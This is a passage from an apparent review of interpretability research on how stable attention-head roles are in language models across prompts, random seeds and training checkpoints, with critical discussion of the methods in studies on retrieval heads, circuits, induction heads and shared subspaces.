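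Which heads are active at each step affects the output. Switching off those heads damaged recall much more than switching off the same average number of top-ranked heads from the fixed list. Part of this difference comes from the method, because the researchers chose the active heads by checking which ones were attending to the right token at that moment. When they switched off 20 active heads per step, Llama's accuracy fell from 1 to 0, even though several heads from the fixed top 20 became active in response.

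A fixed list of heads can still be good enough. In a question-answering system that used five heads to find relevant passages, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.56 when the heads were chosen at each step and 0.51 when they were fixed. Llama-3.2-3B did better with fixed heads, scoring 0.54 against 0.50.

### Instructions and worked examples

A larger change is to present the same task in a different way. One can ask a model for the capital of Egypt with an instruction ("Map a country to its capital city") or with worked examples, such as Japan with Tokyo and Chile with Santiago. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared the heads involved in each style on about 50 simple tasks.

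They ranked heads by a causal test. For each task, they recorded a head's average output on prompts the model answered correctly. They inserted that output into a prompt with no useful information about the task, such as one with shuffled answers, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The 20 heads with the largest effects across tasks formed the list for that style.

The two lists of 20 heads shared 7 heads in Llama-3.2-3B and 4 in Llama-3.1-8B, which are Jaccard overlaps of 0.21 and 0.11. Random lists would share fewer than one head on average, so the overlap is far above chance, but most of the heads differ. The top heads barely changed between short and long instructions, so sampling noise probably doesn't explain most of the difference between the lists, although Davidson and colleagues ran each setting with only one random seed. The effects of instructions were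 also weaker and spread over more heads, so the order near the cutoff of 20 may be somewhat arbitrary.

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) defined a head's role differently and found more consistency across prompts. They identified the words that each head's output most promotes and looked for heads whose words name the task. On prompts asking for an antonym, for example, some heads promote "opposite" and "reverse". Across 17 tasks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an average of 73 percent of these "lexical task heads" were shared between prompts that gave instructions and prompts that gave worked examples.

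Davidson and colleagues tested the same model, so different weights cannot explain the gap between 4 heads in 20 and 73 percent. They looked at the 20 heads with the largest causal effect, while Yang and colleagues checked whether a head's output translates into words that fit the task, and a head can meet either criterion without the other. The labelling rule of Yang and colleagues is also loose, because a head qualifies for a style if just one of its top ten words fits the task on at least 10 percent of prompts. A head could therefore qualify under both styles and still produce no fitting word on most prompts of either kind, so the 73 percent does not measure consistency from prompt to prompt.

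There is causal evidence, though, that the shared heads carry a similar signal in both styles. Yang and colleagues took the heads' average outputs from each style and inserted them into prompts with no task, such as "Japan:". Outputs from both styles raised accuracy by similar amounts, while outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect. The heads also had stronger outputs on prompts that the model answered correctly, and when the researchers boosted the heads' outputs on failed prompts, the model got some of them right. At least some failures therefore seem to occur because a head's usual output is too weak, which a test with a cutoff would record as a lost role.

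### The same facts in a different order

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed only the order of the prompt. Their problems state facts, such as A is true and B is false, and ask whether a logical expression, such as "not A or not B", is true. One version puts the facts before the expression and the other puts them after it. With both versions, in all four models, the facts had their main effect in earlier layers than the expression, and the expression in earlier layers than the final query, although the stages moved by a few layers between versions.

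It is less clear whether individual heads kept their roles. Chen and colleagues sorted the heads that mattered for the task into three groups. "Splitting" heads attend to the commas between clauses, "transmission" heads gather information within a clause, and "fact-retrieval" heads attend back to the words "True" and "False". Qwen3-8B had 66 splitting, 129 transmission and 175 fact-retrieval heads when the facts came first, and 116, 114 and 167 when the expression came first.

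At least 50 heads therefore gained the splitting label when the order changed. The similar totals for the other two roles don't show that the same heads filled them, since heads could have swapped labels. The classifier also gives every selected head whichever of the three labels fits best, so finding all three roles under both orders is weak evidence that the roles are stable. The layer-level result is stronger because it doesn't depend on these labels.

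### Heads with conditional roles

Some heads do different jobs on different inputs. In the study by Yang and colleagues, head 25 of layer 16 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "cities" when the task is to name a capital and "companies" when the task is to name a product's maker. Whether this head is stable depends on how one describes its role. It stops promoting "cities" when the task changes, but in both tasks it promotes the word for the kind of answer the task calls for.

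Induction heads have a conditional role by definition, so it would be odd to call one unstable because it attends elsewhere when the current token has not appeared before. It is better to state the role with its condition, and to call the head unstable if it behaves differently on new prompts that meet that condition.

Defining a head's role with a condition only works if the condition is stated before the test. Any head could count as stable if enough exceptions were added afterwards. A condition such as "when the current token has appeared before" is useful because researchers can check it from the prompt alone and apply it to an unlimited number of new cases.

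Lin and colleagues offer some evidence that the set of active retrieval heads changes according to a rule. They trained a small network to predict the active heads from the model's final hidden state, and it did well, with F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.80 to 0.86. But the model computes that state after its heads have acted, so the network may partly be detecting activity that has already happened. The hidden state also correlated strongly with head activity one or two tokens later, which is better evidence of a rule. Neither result identifies the condition under which a particular head becomes active.

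Changing the prompt can also change a head's internal signals without changing its general role. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes work by Franco and colleagues (2026) on tasks like the "Mary and John" sentences, where different sentence templates led to different families of circuits. A name-mover head could still be a name mover in each template but carry quite different signals.

### Disagreement within a model as a yardstick

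When two models are tested with different prompts, their top heads may differ because of the prompts rather than the models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 20 task heads found with worked examples and those found with instructions have an overlap of only 0.11. A researcher might test an older base model with worked examples and its chat-tuned successor with instructions, since chat models are better at following them. An overlap of 0.11 between those two lists would not be evidence that the models differ. Changing the test can have a similar effect, as Bayram's two retrieval tests showed, and the stability score also falls as prompts get longer.

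One way to allow for this is to give two models, 1 and 2, two independent sets of prompts of the same kind, A and B. With J for the overlap between two lists of heads, the excess disagreement between the models is

D = ½[J(1A, 1B) + J(2A, 2B)] − ½[J(1A, 2B) + J(2A, 1B)]

The first bracket measures how well each model agrees with itself on new prompts, and the second measures how well the two models agree with each other on new prompts. If the models are the same, D should be close to zero. If each model has an overlap of 0.60 with itself and the two have an overlap of 0.55 with each other, only 0.05 of the disagreement is due to the models. Using the same prompts for both models in the second bracket could hide a real difference, because it would remove the prompt noise there but not in the first.

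The formula assumes that heads with the same number correspond. For refits, both bracketed terms should use the same best-match search. A positive D would not show that the models compute anything differently. The frequency bands in Pythia had a small but reliable gap of this kind, but it made almost no difference to what the circuits could do.

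## What changes when a model is retrained from a new random seed

A model retrained from a new random seed keeps none of the original model's weights. Any resemblance between the two models' heads must therefore come from the architecture, data and training settings they share.

### An experiment with 1,210 models

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Bali and colleagues (ICML 2026) trained 1,210 small language models in 26 configurations.

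| | Smaller designs | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2, 4 or 8 | 12 |
| Heads per layer | 8 or 16 | 12 |
| MLP blocks | With or without | With |
| Length of residual-stream vectors | 512 | 768 |
| Training text | 2 billion tokens of C4 (web pages) | 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText (a copy of GPT-2's training text) |
| Configurations | 24 | 2 |
| Refits per configuration | 50 | 5 |

Half of the configurations used the Adam optimiser and half used AdamW, which adds weight decay, shrinking the weights slightly at every step.

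The smaller models share a corpus and a vector length, so comparing them shows the effect of depth, although the deeper models also have more parameters. The 12-layer models also differ in training text, vector length, tokeniser and number of retraining runs, any of which could explain a difference between them and the eight-layer models. Even the 12-layer models have only 124 million parameters, so the experiment provides little evidence about how large models behave.

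### The dip in the middle layers

Bali and colleagues gave every refit the same 100 prompts and scored how closely each attention head matched heads in the other refits. In the eight-layer model with eight heads per layer and MLP blocks, trained with Adam, the average score was 1.0 in the first layer, fell to about 0.70 in the fifth, and rose again towards the last. Every first-layer head therefore had a nearly identical match in all 49 other refits, while only some middle-layer heads had good matches.

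First-layer heads have an advantage in stability because they read only the token and position embeddings. Heads in the fifth layer also read the output of four earlier layers, so differences between training runs could build up. But this buildup can't be the whole explanation, because stability recovers in the last layers.

The dip in stability also appeared in other configurations. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was between 40 and 80 percent of the way through the network. In an eight-layer model, that range covers only layers four to six, so the least stable layer is unlikely to have been there by chance in all eight configurations of that depth.

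The middle layers also had the most distinctive heads, so part of the dip may come from a lower chance level there. Another possible explanation is that middle heads do specialised work, which training can divide among them in many ways. Without a measured chance level for each layer, it is hard to tell these explanations apart or to judge how good a match 0.70 is.

Some middle heads may have moved to a different layer. When Bali and colleagues searched all layers for matches, they found them in neighbouring layers more often for middle heads than for early or late ones. But the wider search raised scores only slightly, so movement between layers explains little of the dip in the middle layers.

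The gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models, most clearly in those with 8 and 12 layers. The gap would grow somewhat even if depth had no effect, because the range of eight numbers tends to be larger than the range of two. If each layer's stability were a random draw from the same normal distribution, the expected gap would be 1.1 standard deviations for two layers, 2.1 for four, 2.8 for eight and 3.3 for twelve. The consistent location of the dip is therefore better evidence of a real pattern than the size of the gap.

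The gap was also slightly larger with 8 heads per layer than with 16, which may only reflect the smaller pool of candidates.

Stability fell as prompts grew from 5 to 50 words, most clearly in the middle layers, though part of the fall comes from the measure itself. The models can read 1,024 tokens at once, so stability on long documents could be lower than any reported score.

### Whether unstable heads matter more

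Differences between refits would matter less if the unstable heads contributed little to the model's predictions. To check this, Bali and colleagues took one refit of each configuration, ablated one head at a time, and recorded the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They then correlated these rises with the heads' stability within each layer.

The correlations between a head's stability and the damage caused by removing it were small and noisy but tended to become more negative in later layers. Removing an unstable head from a late layer tended to do more damage than removing a stable head from the same layer. The evidence is thin. With eight heads in a layer, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.71 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. With twelve heads, it must be stronger than about 0.58.

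Attention sinks, heads that put nearly all their weight on the first token, could produce the same trend. They are easy to match between models trained from different seeds, and removing them may do little harm because they pass on little information. If a late layer contained both sinks and other heads, the sinks would look more stable and less important than the rest. Repeating the analysis without the sinks would test this.

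Bali and colleagues suggest that the components most critical to performance may be the hardest to reproduce. But their correlations compare heads only within a layer, so they do not show that the most important heads in the whole model are unstable. Those heads could be in the first layer, where every head had a close match.

The researchers also compared what heads write, which the stability score does not measure. For each head, they measured the distances between its outputs on different prompts, then used these distances to place heads from many configurations on a two-dimensional map. Heads clustered by relative depth, so a head halfway through a shallow model tended to be near heads halfway through a deeper one. This suggests that a head's role depends more on its relative depth than on the exact architecture, but it does not show that individual heads recur. The distances also depend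 on the size of a head's outputs, so if outputs grow through the network, that alone could produce clusters by depth.

### The residual stream compared with the heads

Models of the same design trained from different seeds perform about equally well, even though their heads differ. Bali and colleagues therefore asked whether the residual stream, to which all the heads add their outputs, was more consistent. They recorded it after each attention block and compared the models using CKA, which measures how similarly two models arrange the same inputs. The residual stream scored higher than the heads in every type of architecture they tested and with both optimisers.

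A head in one training run may have no full match in another because later layers read the sum of the heads' outputs, not each output separately. For example, one head might write a + b in the first run, while two heads write a and b separately in the second. The residual stream receives the same update in both runs, but neither head in the second fully matches the head in the first.

The measurements don't show how much more stable the residual stream is than the heads, however, because the two scores are on different scales. The stability score requires a single head in one training run to match a single head in another. CKA compares whole layers and ignores any rotation of their vectors, so it is a less strict test by design.

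The two scores also have different chance levels, and the study corrects for neither. A fairer test would apply CKA to both the heads' outputs and the residual stream, and compare each result with the score from shuffled inputs.

### When and where previous-token heads form

Few researchers can afford to retrain a model many times, so much of the other evidence comes from one public collection, *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025). It contains 45 new training runs of the Pythia models, with nine new seeds for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run lasted 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens, and has 154 saved checkpoints.

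In these retraining runs, the seed changes both the starting weights and the order of the documents. The training software shuffles documents before joining them into sequences of fixed length, so each run trained on different sequences made from the same text. Differences between runs could therefore come from the starting weights, the data order or both.

Pythia models retrained from new seeds also differ somewhat in their answers. Van der Wal and colleagues found similar accuracy across most runs of the same model size but only moderate agreement on individual multiple-choice questions. Agreement was about 0.5 from step 10,000 to the end of training, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the differences between the models' heads may therefore reflect differences in what the models predict.

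Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters, seeds 3 and 4, had sudden spikes in training loss and final accuracy that was unusual for their size. Such runs are a risk for studies with few refits. If one of them were the anchor for a stability score, it would affect every comparison.

Trott used nine seeds at each of four sizes to study previous-token heads. The test text was ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. For every head, he averaged the weight that each token gave to the one before it:

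R_h = (1/(n − 1)) Σ_i A_h(i, i − 1)

Here n is the number of tokens in a sentence, A_h(i, i − 1) is the weight from token i to the previous token, and the sum starts at the second token. He then followed the highest-scoring head in each model through 16 checkpoints.

In all four model sizes, the highest score rose sharply at around 1,000 steps (about 2 billion tokens). A single curve fitted to all the models explained 95 percent of the variation in their scores. Larger models started slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached higher peaks. On average, the curves of two seeds correlated at 0.99 when the models were the same size and 0.95 when they were different sizes.

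These correlations make the timing look more exact than it is. Any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly. Each early checkpoint also comes at about twice the step of the one before, with none between steps 512 and 1,000, so a head that formed at step 600 would look much like one that formed at step 950. The data are good evidence that previous-token heads form in the same early period under every seed, but not that they form at the same step.

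The head's layer was less predictable than when it formed, although later layers gave less weight to the previous token on average. For this role, models retrained from new seeds seem to develop the same kind of head at roughly the same point in training, but not necessarily in exactly the same place. This is close to strong universality if one considers only the heads' roles and not their locations in the model.

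However, previous-token heads are an easy case. They do something simple that is useful for predicting text, and Trott chose them partly because he expected them to form even in small models. A specialised head in a middle layer may be much less likely to reappear. Trott also measured only attention, so the heads may use the previous token in different ways.

### Attention added up over all heads

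Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, offer indirect evidence on whether retraining changes the heads' combined attention less than it changes individual heads. They studied 67 language models trained by different developers. For each token in a document, they averaged the attention it receives from each head, weighted this by the size of what the head writes from that token, and added up the results across heads. This gives one number per token, however many heads the model has.

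The average effect of a token's position was removed before the models were compared, which limits how much attention sinks can inflate the agreement. Each model was then compared with the average of the others. The correlation was 0.87 when both came from the same document and 0.02 when they came from different documents, so the agreement depends on the text. Many of these models differ in architecture, training data and tokeniser. Models retrained from a new seed share all three, so they should agree at least as closely.

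Maiorca and colleagues also offer an explanation, proving that two models with similar next-token scores, including when the input changes slightly, must be similarly sensitive to each input token. The proof assumes that both models respond smoothly to changes, that each prediction depends on the token just before it, and that the influence of distant tokens fades. It does not cover attention directly, but in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a token's combined attention correlated at 0.64 with the model's sensitivity to it.

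If this explanation is right, models agree on which tokens matter because they make similar predictions, and they would agree whichever heads produced those predictions. Results from two language models without attention heads, Mamba and RWKV-4, support this. They use other mechanisms to carry information between tokens, yet their sensitivity matched the combined attention of the 67 models about as well as a transformer's sensitivity did. Models can therefore agree closely on combined attention even if their heads are very different.

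### Shared subspaces

Another way to look for what refits have in common is to start from a task and find the part of the residual stream that the model needs for it. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, calls such a part an algorithmic core. It is a subspace, a small set of directions within a layer's much larger space of possible activations. The method for finding it has four steps:

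1. Run the model on N inputs, record the activations at one layer and subtract their average. This gives a matrix H with one row per input.
2. For each input, calculate how much the task's outputs would change if the activations moved slightly in each direction. Stack these sensitivities into a matrix J.
3. Factorise the product as HJᵀ = UΣVᵀ, a singular value decomposition. The largest values in Σ belong to directions in which the activations vary a lot and the outputs are sensitive.
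4. Take the first r columns of U and map them back into activation space with HᵀU_r. The result spans the core.

Using both matrices matters because a direction can vary widely without affecting the answer, or affect the answer strongly but hardly ever vary. Ablation then tests the core, which is sufficient if the model still does the task with only the core, and necessary if performance falls to about chance without it.

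Schiffman trained three one-layer transformers, from different seeds, to predict a random sequence of four states in which each state depended only on the one before it. The networks' weights had almost no similarity, but each network had a three-dimensional core that was both necessary and sufficient for the task. The cores pointed in almost entirely different directions, with overlaps of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their contents correlated at about 0.99 after the best linear mapping between them.

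Both results are close to what the task would produce anyway. Two randomly oriented three-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space overlap by about 3/64, or 0.05, so the low overlap only shows that the networks had no common orientation. The high correlation is also unsurprising, because a network that predicts this sequence well must tell four states apart, and four points fit in three dimensions. A linear mapping plus a shift can turn almost any such set into any other.

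A second experiment used clock arithmetic with 53 hours, the same kind of task that Chughtai and colleagues studied. All three transformers learned to solve it with rotations, but the seed affected which rotations they used. This fits weak universality, as do the results of Chughtai and colleagues. Over much longer training with weight decay, the networks added redundant rotations and their cores grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions, so the size of a core depends on the length of training as well as on the task.

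Schiffman then applied the method to six language models, from GPT-2 small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The models differ in size, and those from different families also differ in architecture and training data, so they are not retrained copies of one model. In each one, a single direction largely controlled whether the model chose a singular or a plural verb. After "The key next to the cabinets", reversing that direction cut the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75.

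Prompts' positions along this direction correlated at 0.62 to 0.94 between model families. Some correlation is inevitable, because any model that chooses verbs correctly must distinguish singular from plural. But the correlations stayed positive after Schiffman controlled for whether the subject and a nearby distracting noun were singular or plural, so the models also share finer distinctions between prompts.

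Wang and colleagues traced the "Mary and John" task to 26 heads in GPT-2 small, so results on this task can be compared more closely with work on heads. In all six models, Schiffman found two linked cores, one at the repeated name and one at the final token, which together had 16 to 143 dimensions. The models almost always favoured the right name with only these cores, and performed close to chance without them.

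A linear rule predicts how the second core changes when the first does. On average, a rule fitted in one model explained 60 percent of the change in another model's second core, compared with 77 percent for a rule fitted in that other model. This transfer is better evidence of a shared computation than the existence of the cores, since any model that solves the task must carry the answer somewhere. Sun and Toneva found little agreement between GPT-2 and Pythia on the same task, but they compared the models' wider internal representations, so differences outside the cores could have lowered agreement. Pythia was also not one of the six models.

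These experiments don't show whether the models have matching heads, because the same core could get its contents from one head in one retrained model and from several in another. Cores therefore support weak universality but don't count against strong universality.

### Rotating one refit onto another

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) makes the bolder claim that retrained models compute the same function in coordinates that differ by a rotation. If so, directions in two models' residual streams would look unrelated only because each training run oriented its stream differently.

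To find the rotation, McCann ran the same text through two refits. Let A_0 and A_N be their centred activations at the same point in the network. The best rotation R is the orthogonal matrix that minimizes the difference between A_N R and A_0. Orthogonal matrices preserve lengths and angles, so R can rotate or reflect the activations but cannot stretch them. If the singular value decomposition of A_NᵀA_0 is UΣVᵀ, then R = UVᵀ.

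McCann tested the rotations with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of features. The test used nine 70-million-parameter Pythia models, each trained from a different random seed. An autoencoder trained on one model failed on the others, and in most layers its reconstructions were worse than predicting the average activation. After rotation, it explained 85 to 99 percent of the variance.

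A control experiment weakens this evidence of shared features. McCann also studied a two-layer transformer trained on sequences of nested brackets. In that model, the autoencoder explained 94 to 98 percent of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. It explained about 98 to 99 percent of the variance in real activations from another refit after they were rotated into place. Good reconstruction may therefore show little more than that the rotation aligned the directions in which the two refits' activations vary most. McCann reports this control only for the bracket model.

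Comparing individual features is a stricter test. In the Pythia refits, a feature's activity in one refit was almost uncorrelated with its activity in another before rotation. After rotation, the average correlation was between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer. Even at 0.44, a feature's activity in one refit accounts for only about 19 percent of the variation in its activity in the other.

Even without any rotation, nearly every dictionary entry in the intermediate layers had a close match in the dictionary of another refit, with an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. This is hard to reconcile with the rotation account, because McCann also finds that the rotations between refits look completely random. In randomly rotated coordinates, the best match among 4,096 entries of length 512 should have a cosine of only about 0.16. The autoencoders may have started from the same random dictionary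 and kept much of it, which would explain the matches but make them weak evidence about the models.

If two refits differed only by a rotation of the residual stream, each head's query and key matrices could absorb the rotation, so the attention patterns would be the same and every head would have a stability score of 1. Bali and colleagues found scores of about 0.70 in a middle layer, so a rotation cannot be the whole difference, at least in their models. A true change of coordinates would also use the same rotation at every layer, because all layers add to the same residual stream, but McCann fitted a separate rotation at each point.

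McCann proposes a version of universality in which features and circuits count as the same if a rotation maps one onto the other. If every part of a refit matched the original in this way, universality would be strong. The bracket model, which has eight heads and two MLP blocks, allows a direct test because its refits behave almost identically. McCann aligned four refits with the original network, then compared how much damage removing each component did. The damage correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69 between the original and the refits.

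This suggests that the refits divide the same work differently among their components, as weak universality predicts. But the comparison covers only ten components and depends on pairing the heads correctly. The search for the best alignment started from only 16 of the 576 possible head orders, and any wrongly paired heads would probably have lowered the correlation.

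## How head roles shift during a single training run

Each head keeps the same index throughout a training run, so researchers can track it across checkpoints. Such studies find that the main head roles appear early, often within the first few percent of training, but that individual heads continue to gain and lose these roles long afterwards.

### The early transition

The first detailed evidence came from Olsson and colleagues, who followed 34 transformers through training. They scored each head for induction on repeated random tokens. They also measured each model's gain from context, defined as its loss at the 50th token of a text minus its loss at the 500th. In models with more than one layer, both measures jumped in the same narrow window, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. The gain from context rose from less than 0.15 nats (a unit of loss) to about 0.4 and stayed there for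 the rest of training.

One experiment manipulated the cause. An ordinary induction head needs an earlier layer to record which token came before each token. The researchers removed that need by letting every head blend each token's key with the key of the token before it:

k_j ← σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}

Here α is a number the head learns, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models, which otherwise lacked the jump in gain from context, showed it, and deeper models showed it earlier. The timing of the transition therefore depends at least partly on how hard it is to perform induction with a given architecture.

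The gain from context stays flat after the transition, but Olsson and colleagues warned that the mechanisms behind it may still change. Their larger models had only about 15 checkpoints each, too few to follow individual heads closely.

### The same algorithm with different heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied what happens after the transition by finding circuits in Pythia models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, over the full 300 billion tokens of training. For each checkpoint and task, they searched for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80 percent of the model's performance. They then scored the heads in that circuit for known roles.

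Roles appeared at similar times in models of different sizes. Induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens of training in most models, and name movers between 2 and 8 billion. But in Pythia-160M, the heads that filled particular roles changed during training. Head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Head 9 of layer 5 was the main "successor" head, which raises the probability of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this behaviour near the end of training, as head 0 of layer 11 began to show more of it.

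This coincidence in timing is the evidence that the second head took over from the first. Tigges and colleagues suggest that the model may have some way of compensating for lost heads, but they do not identify the mechanism. Switching off the old successor head at an earlier checkpoint would test this. If head 11.0's contribution immediately rose, it was probably already a backup. If not, it must have learned the role later, perhaps for unrelated reasons.

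The researchers tested more directly whether the model's algorithm had changed, using the "Mary and John" task. They first worked out how the finished Pythia-160M solves it:

1. Induction heads detect that one name has occurred twice. Larger models also use duplicate-token heads for this.
2. "S-inhibition" heads use that information to steer the name movers away from the repeated name.
3. Name movers raise the probability of the other name, while copy-suppression heads lower that of the repeated one.

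The corresponding heads in GPT-2 small hurt performance, but in Pythia copy suppression helps.

For each step, the researchers blocked the relevant heads' influence on the next stage and measured the damage. They divided this by the damage from blocking every component that could have had the same influence, so a result of 70 percent means that the heads with the expected role account for 70 percent of the effect. The researchers identified these heads again at each checkpoint, so a new head could fill an old role without lowering the result. If the model had switched to another method, the percentage should have dropped.

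Once the circuit had formed, the share of the effect that came from components in the expected roles did not drop sharply in any model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Most results were above 50 percent, and those for the last step were above 70 percent. This is good evidence that the broad algorithm survives changes in its heads, but it covers only one simple task and one model family. At some steps, up to half of the effect came from components outside the expected roles.

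The lists of components in the circuits changed more. Tigges and colleagues measured their Jaccard overlap with earlier checkpoints, smoothed over time, and found that circuits in larger models tended to be more stable. On a gendered-pronoun task, circuits changed a lot even late in training. Some of this change probably comes from the search method, as it did in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Larger models also had larger circuits, in which replacing one component changes the overlap less. Replacing one component gives an overlap of 0.82 in a circuit of ten components and 0.98 in a circuit of a hundred.

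### Early heads that last and early heads that leave

Xu followed induction heads in three models with about a billion active parameters. Pythia 1B was trained on 300 billion tokens, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 1B on about 3 trillion, and OLMoE 1B-7B on about 5 trillion. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which runs each token through only some of its MLP blocks and so uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token. Xu screened every head at up to ten checkpoints of each model, again using a selectivity score of 50 as the cutoff for the induction circuit.

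The screen had already found about two thirds of the heads in the final circuit by the time the models had completed 0.3 to 2 percent of training. This seems to conflict with the low Jaccard overlap between the first set of heads to pass the screen and the final set, which was 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE.

The first result measures recall, the share of final heads that are already present, so it ignores early heads that later drop out. The Jaccard overlap counts those heads. For Pythia and OLMoE, only one set of whole numbers fits the overlaps and head counts that Xu reports. For OLMo, the table relies on Xu's statement that no heads dropped out.

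| | Pythia 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B | OLMo 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads in the first set | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Stayed to the end | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Left | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Joined later | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Heads in the final set | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Recall at that checkpoint | 2/3 | 2/4 | 1/3 |
| Jaccard overlap | 2/6 | 2/7 | 1/3 |

In Pythia, two of the final three heads were also in the starting set, so recall was two thirds. But the two sets together contained six heads, and only those two were in both.

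Different histories can also produce the same overlap. In Pythia, new heads replaced some earlier ones, while in OLMo the overlap is low because other heads joined a first set that had only one member. OLMo's figures don't fully agree, however, because Xu dates the first induction head to about 10 billion tokens but also reports that two of the final three were present by then. By 23 billion tokens at least three heads passed the screen, but the final three were not all present until the last checkpoint. At least one other head must therefore have passed the screen and later dropped out.

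The overlap is a coarse measure because the sets are so small. One of the heads that left Pythia's circuit, L5·H7 (head 7 of layer 5), ended close to the cutoff. If it had stayed above the cutoff, the overlap would have been 3/6 instead of 2/6. Xu found that overlaps stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 for cutoffs from 30 to 100, so some turnover appears at any reasonable cutoff. The overlaps are also well above chance. Pythia's two sets shared two heads, while random sets of five and three from its 128 heads would share 0.12 on average.

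Several heads changed far too much for the cutoff to explain:

| Head | Induction score when the circuit formed | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia L4·H4 | 172 | 182 |
| Pythia L7·H0 | Below the cutoff | 113 |
| OLMoE L7·H15 | 165 | 3 |
| OLMoE L6·H1 | 156 | 1 |
| OLMoE L9·H8 | 25 | 165 |
| OLMo L12·H8 | 1 | 56 |

A score of 165 means the head puts roughly 40 to 65 percent of its attention on the right token, depending on how Xu computed the baseline. A score of 3 means about 1 percent. OLMoE's two strongest early induction heads therefore lost almost all of their induction behavior, while a weak one became very strong. The head that became an induction head late in OLMo's training is a less striking case, because its final score was only just above the cutoff.

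It is hard to tell how these sets relate to the early transition. The first public OLMoE checkpoint comes after 20 billion tokens, so its first set could already differ from the heads that originally learned induction. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) excluded OLMo models on the grounds that even their earliest checkpoints probably came too late. Pythia has early checkpoints, but Xu sampled none between about 1 and 6 billion tokens, when most of the transition takes place.

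Xu also looked for early signs of a head's role in its output, using the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions the output uses across different inputs. In Pythia's L4·H4, the ratio rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens. The head's induction score was still only 4 at 1.07 billion tokens, and it had passed the cutoff by 6.3 billion. In all ten final induction heads that Xu examined, the ratio was high by the time the head passed the cutoff. A high ratio alone would not predict induction, though, because many heads with other functions also have one.

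In all three models, every head that passed the screen for an attention sink was still a sink at the end of training. The number of sinks grew from 7 to 63 in Pythia, 11 to 202 in OLMo and 4 to 176 in OLMoE, though the pace differed between models. The set of heads that attend to their own token changed much more in OLMoE. Their number rose only from 37 to 44, but 22 of the original heads lost the role and 29 others gained it.

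Each of the three models comes from a single training run. In a companion experiment, Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model from six seeds and found that each run used different heads to recall a code word. In another run of Pythia 1B, some heads might well become induction heads and later stop being them, but there is no reason to expect them to be the same heads.

### What becomes of a former induction head

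A head that no longer shows the induction pattern may still help the model with induction. Xu tested this by ablating such heads and measuring accuracy on the random-token sequences from the induction screen. As controls, Xu ablated four to eight random draws of heads from the same layers.

| Heads switched off | Change in accuracy when the circuit formed | Change at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
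| Pythia, three heads that became sinks | −10.2 points | +0.3 |
| OLMoE, all heads that left the circuit | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE L6·H1, which became a duplicate-token head | Not reported | −3.1 |
| OLMoE L10·H2, which became a sink | Not reported | −0.3 |
| OLMoE L3·H15, always a duplicate-token head | Not reported | −3.2 |

Pythia's three former induction heads mattered a great deal at first but made no detectable difference by the end. In OLMoE, the head that became a sink no longer mattered for induction, but the one that became a duplicate-token head still did. The loss of 3.1 points is nearly two thirds of the finished OLMoE's accuracy on these items, which is only about 4.8 percent.

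Xu argues that finding the earlier copy of a token is one step of induction, so the second head changed roles within the same circuit. L3·H15 supports this, because removing it did as much damage even though it was never an induction head. In the standard account of induction, though, a previous-token head performs the earlier step. The ablations show that OLMoE's duplicate-token heads matter for this task, but not how they contribute.

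The comparison of the two outcomes within OLMoE is based on one head of each kind. L7·H15, the other strong head that became a duplicate-token head, was tested only as part of the group. No induction head in Pythia or OLMo clearly became a duplicate-token head, so the change could be specific to OLMoE or even to that training run.

Xu also concludes that the model's ability to do induction is stable while its heads change, but this is doubtful because Pythia's accuracy on this test fell by more than half. Early in training, switching off three heads lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points, so accuracy with them on must have been at least 10.2 percent. The finished model scores about 4 percent. Some heads may have lost their role because the model came to rely less on copying random pairs. The result might differ on ordinary text, which contains many other clues to the next word.

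A head that has stopped contributing to induction may be useful for something else. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) reports that the sink heads in Pythia and OLMo were already important at about 2 billion tokens, when their sink pattern was still far from complete. In OLMoE, the pattern became six times sharper between 419 and 838 billion tokens, but removing the heads did about the same damage before and after. A head's attention pattern and importance can evidently change at different times.

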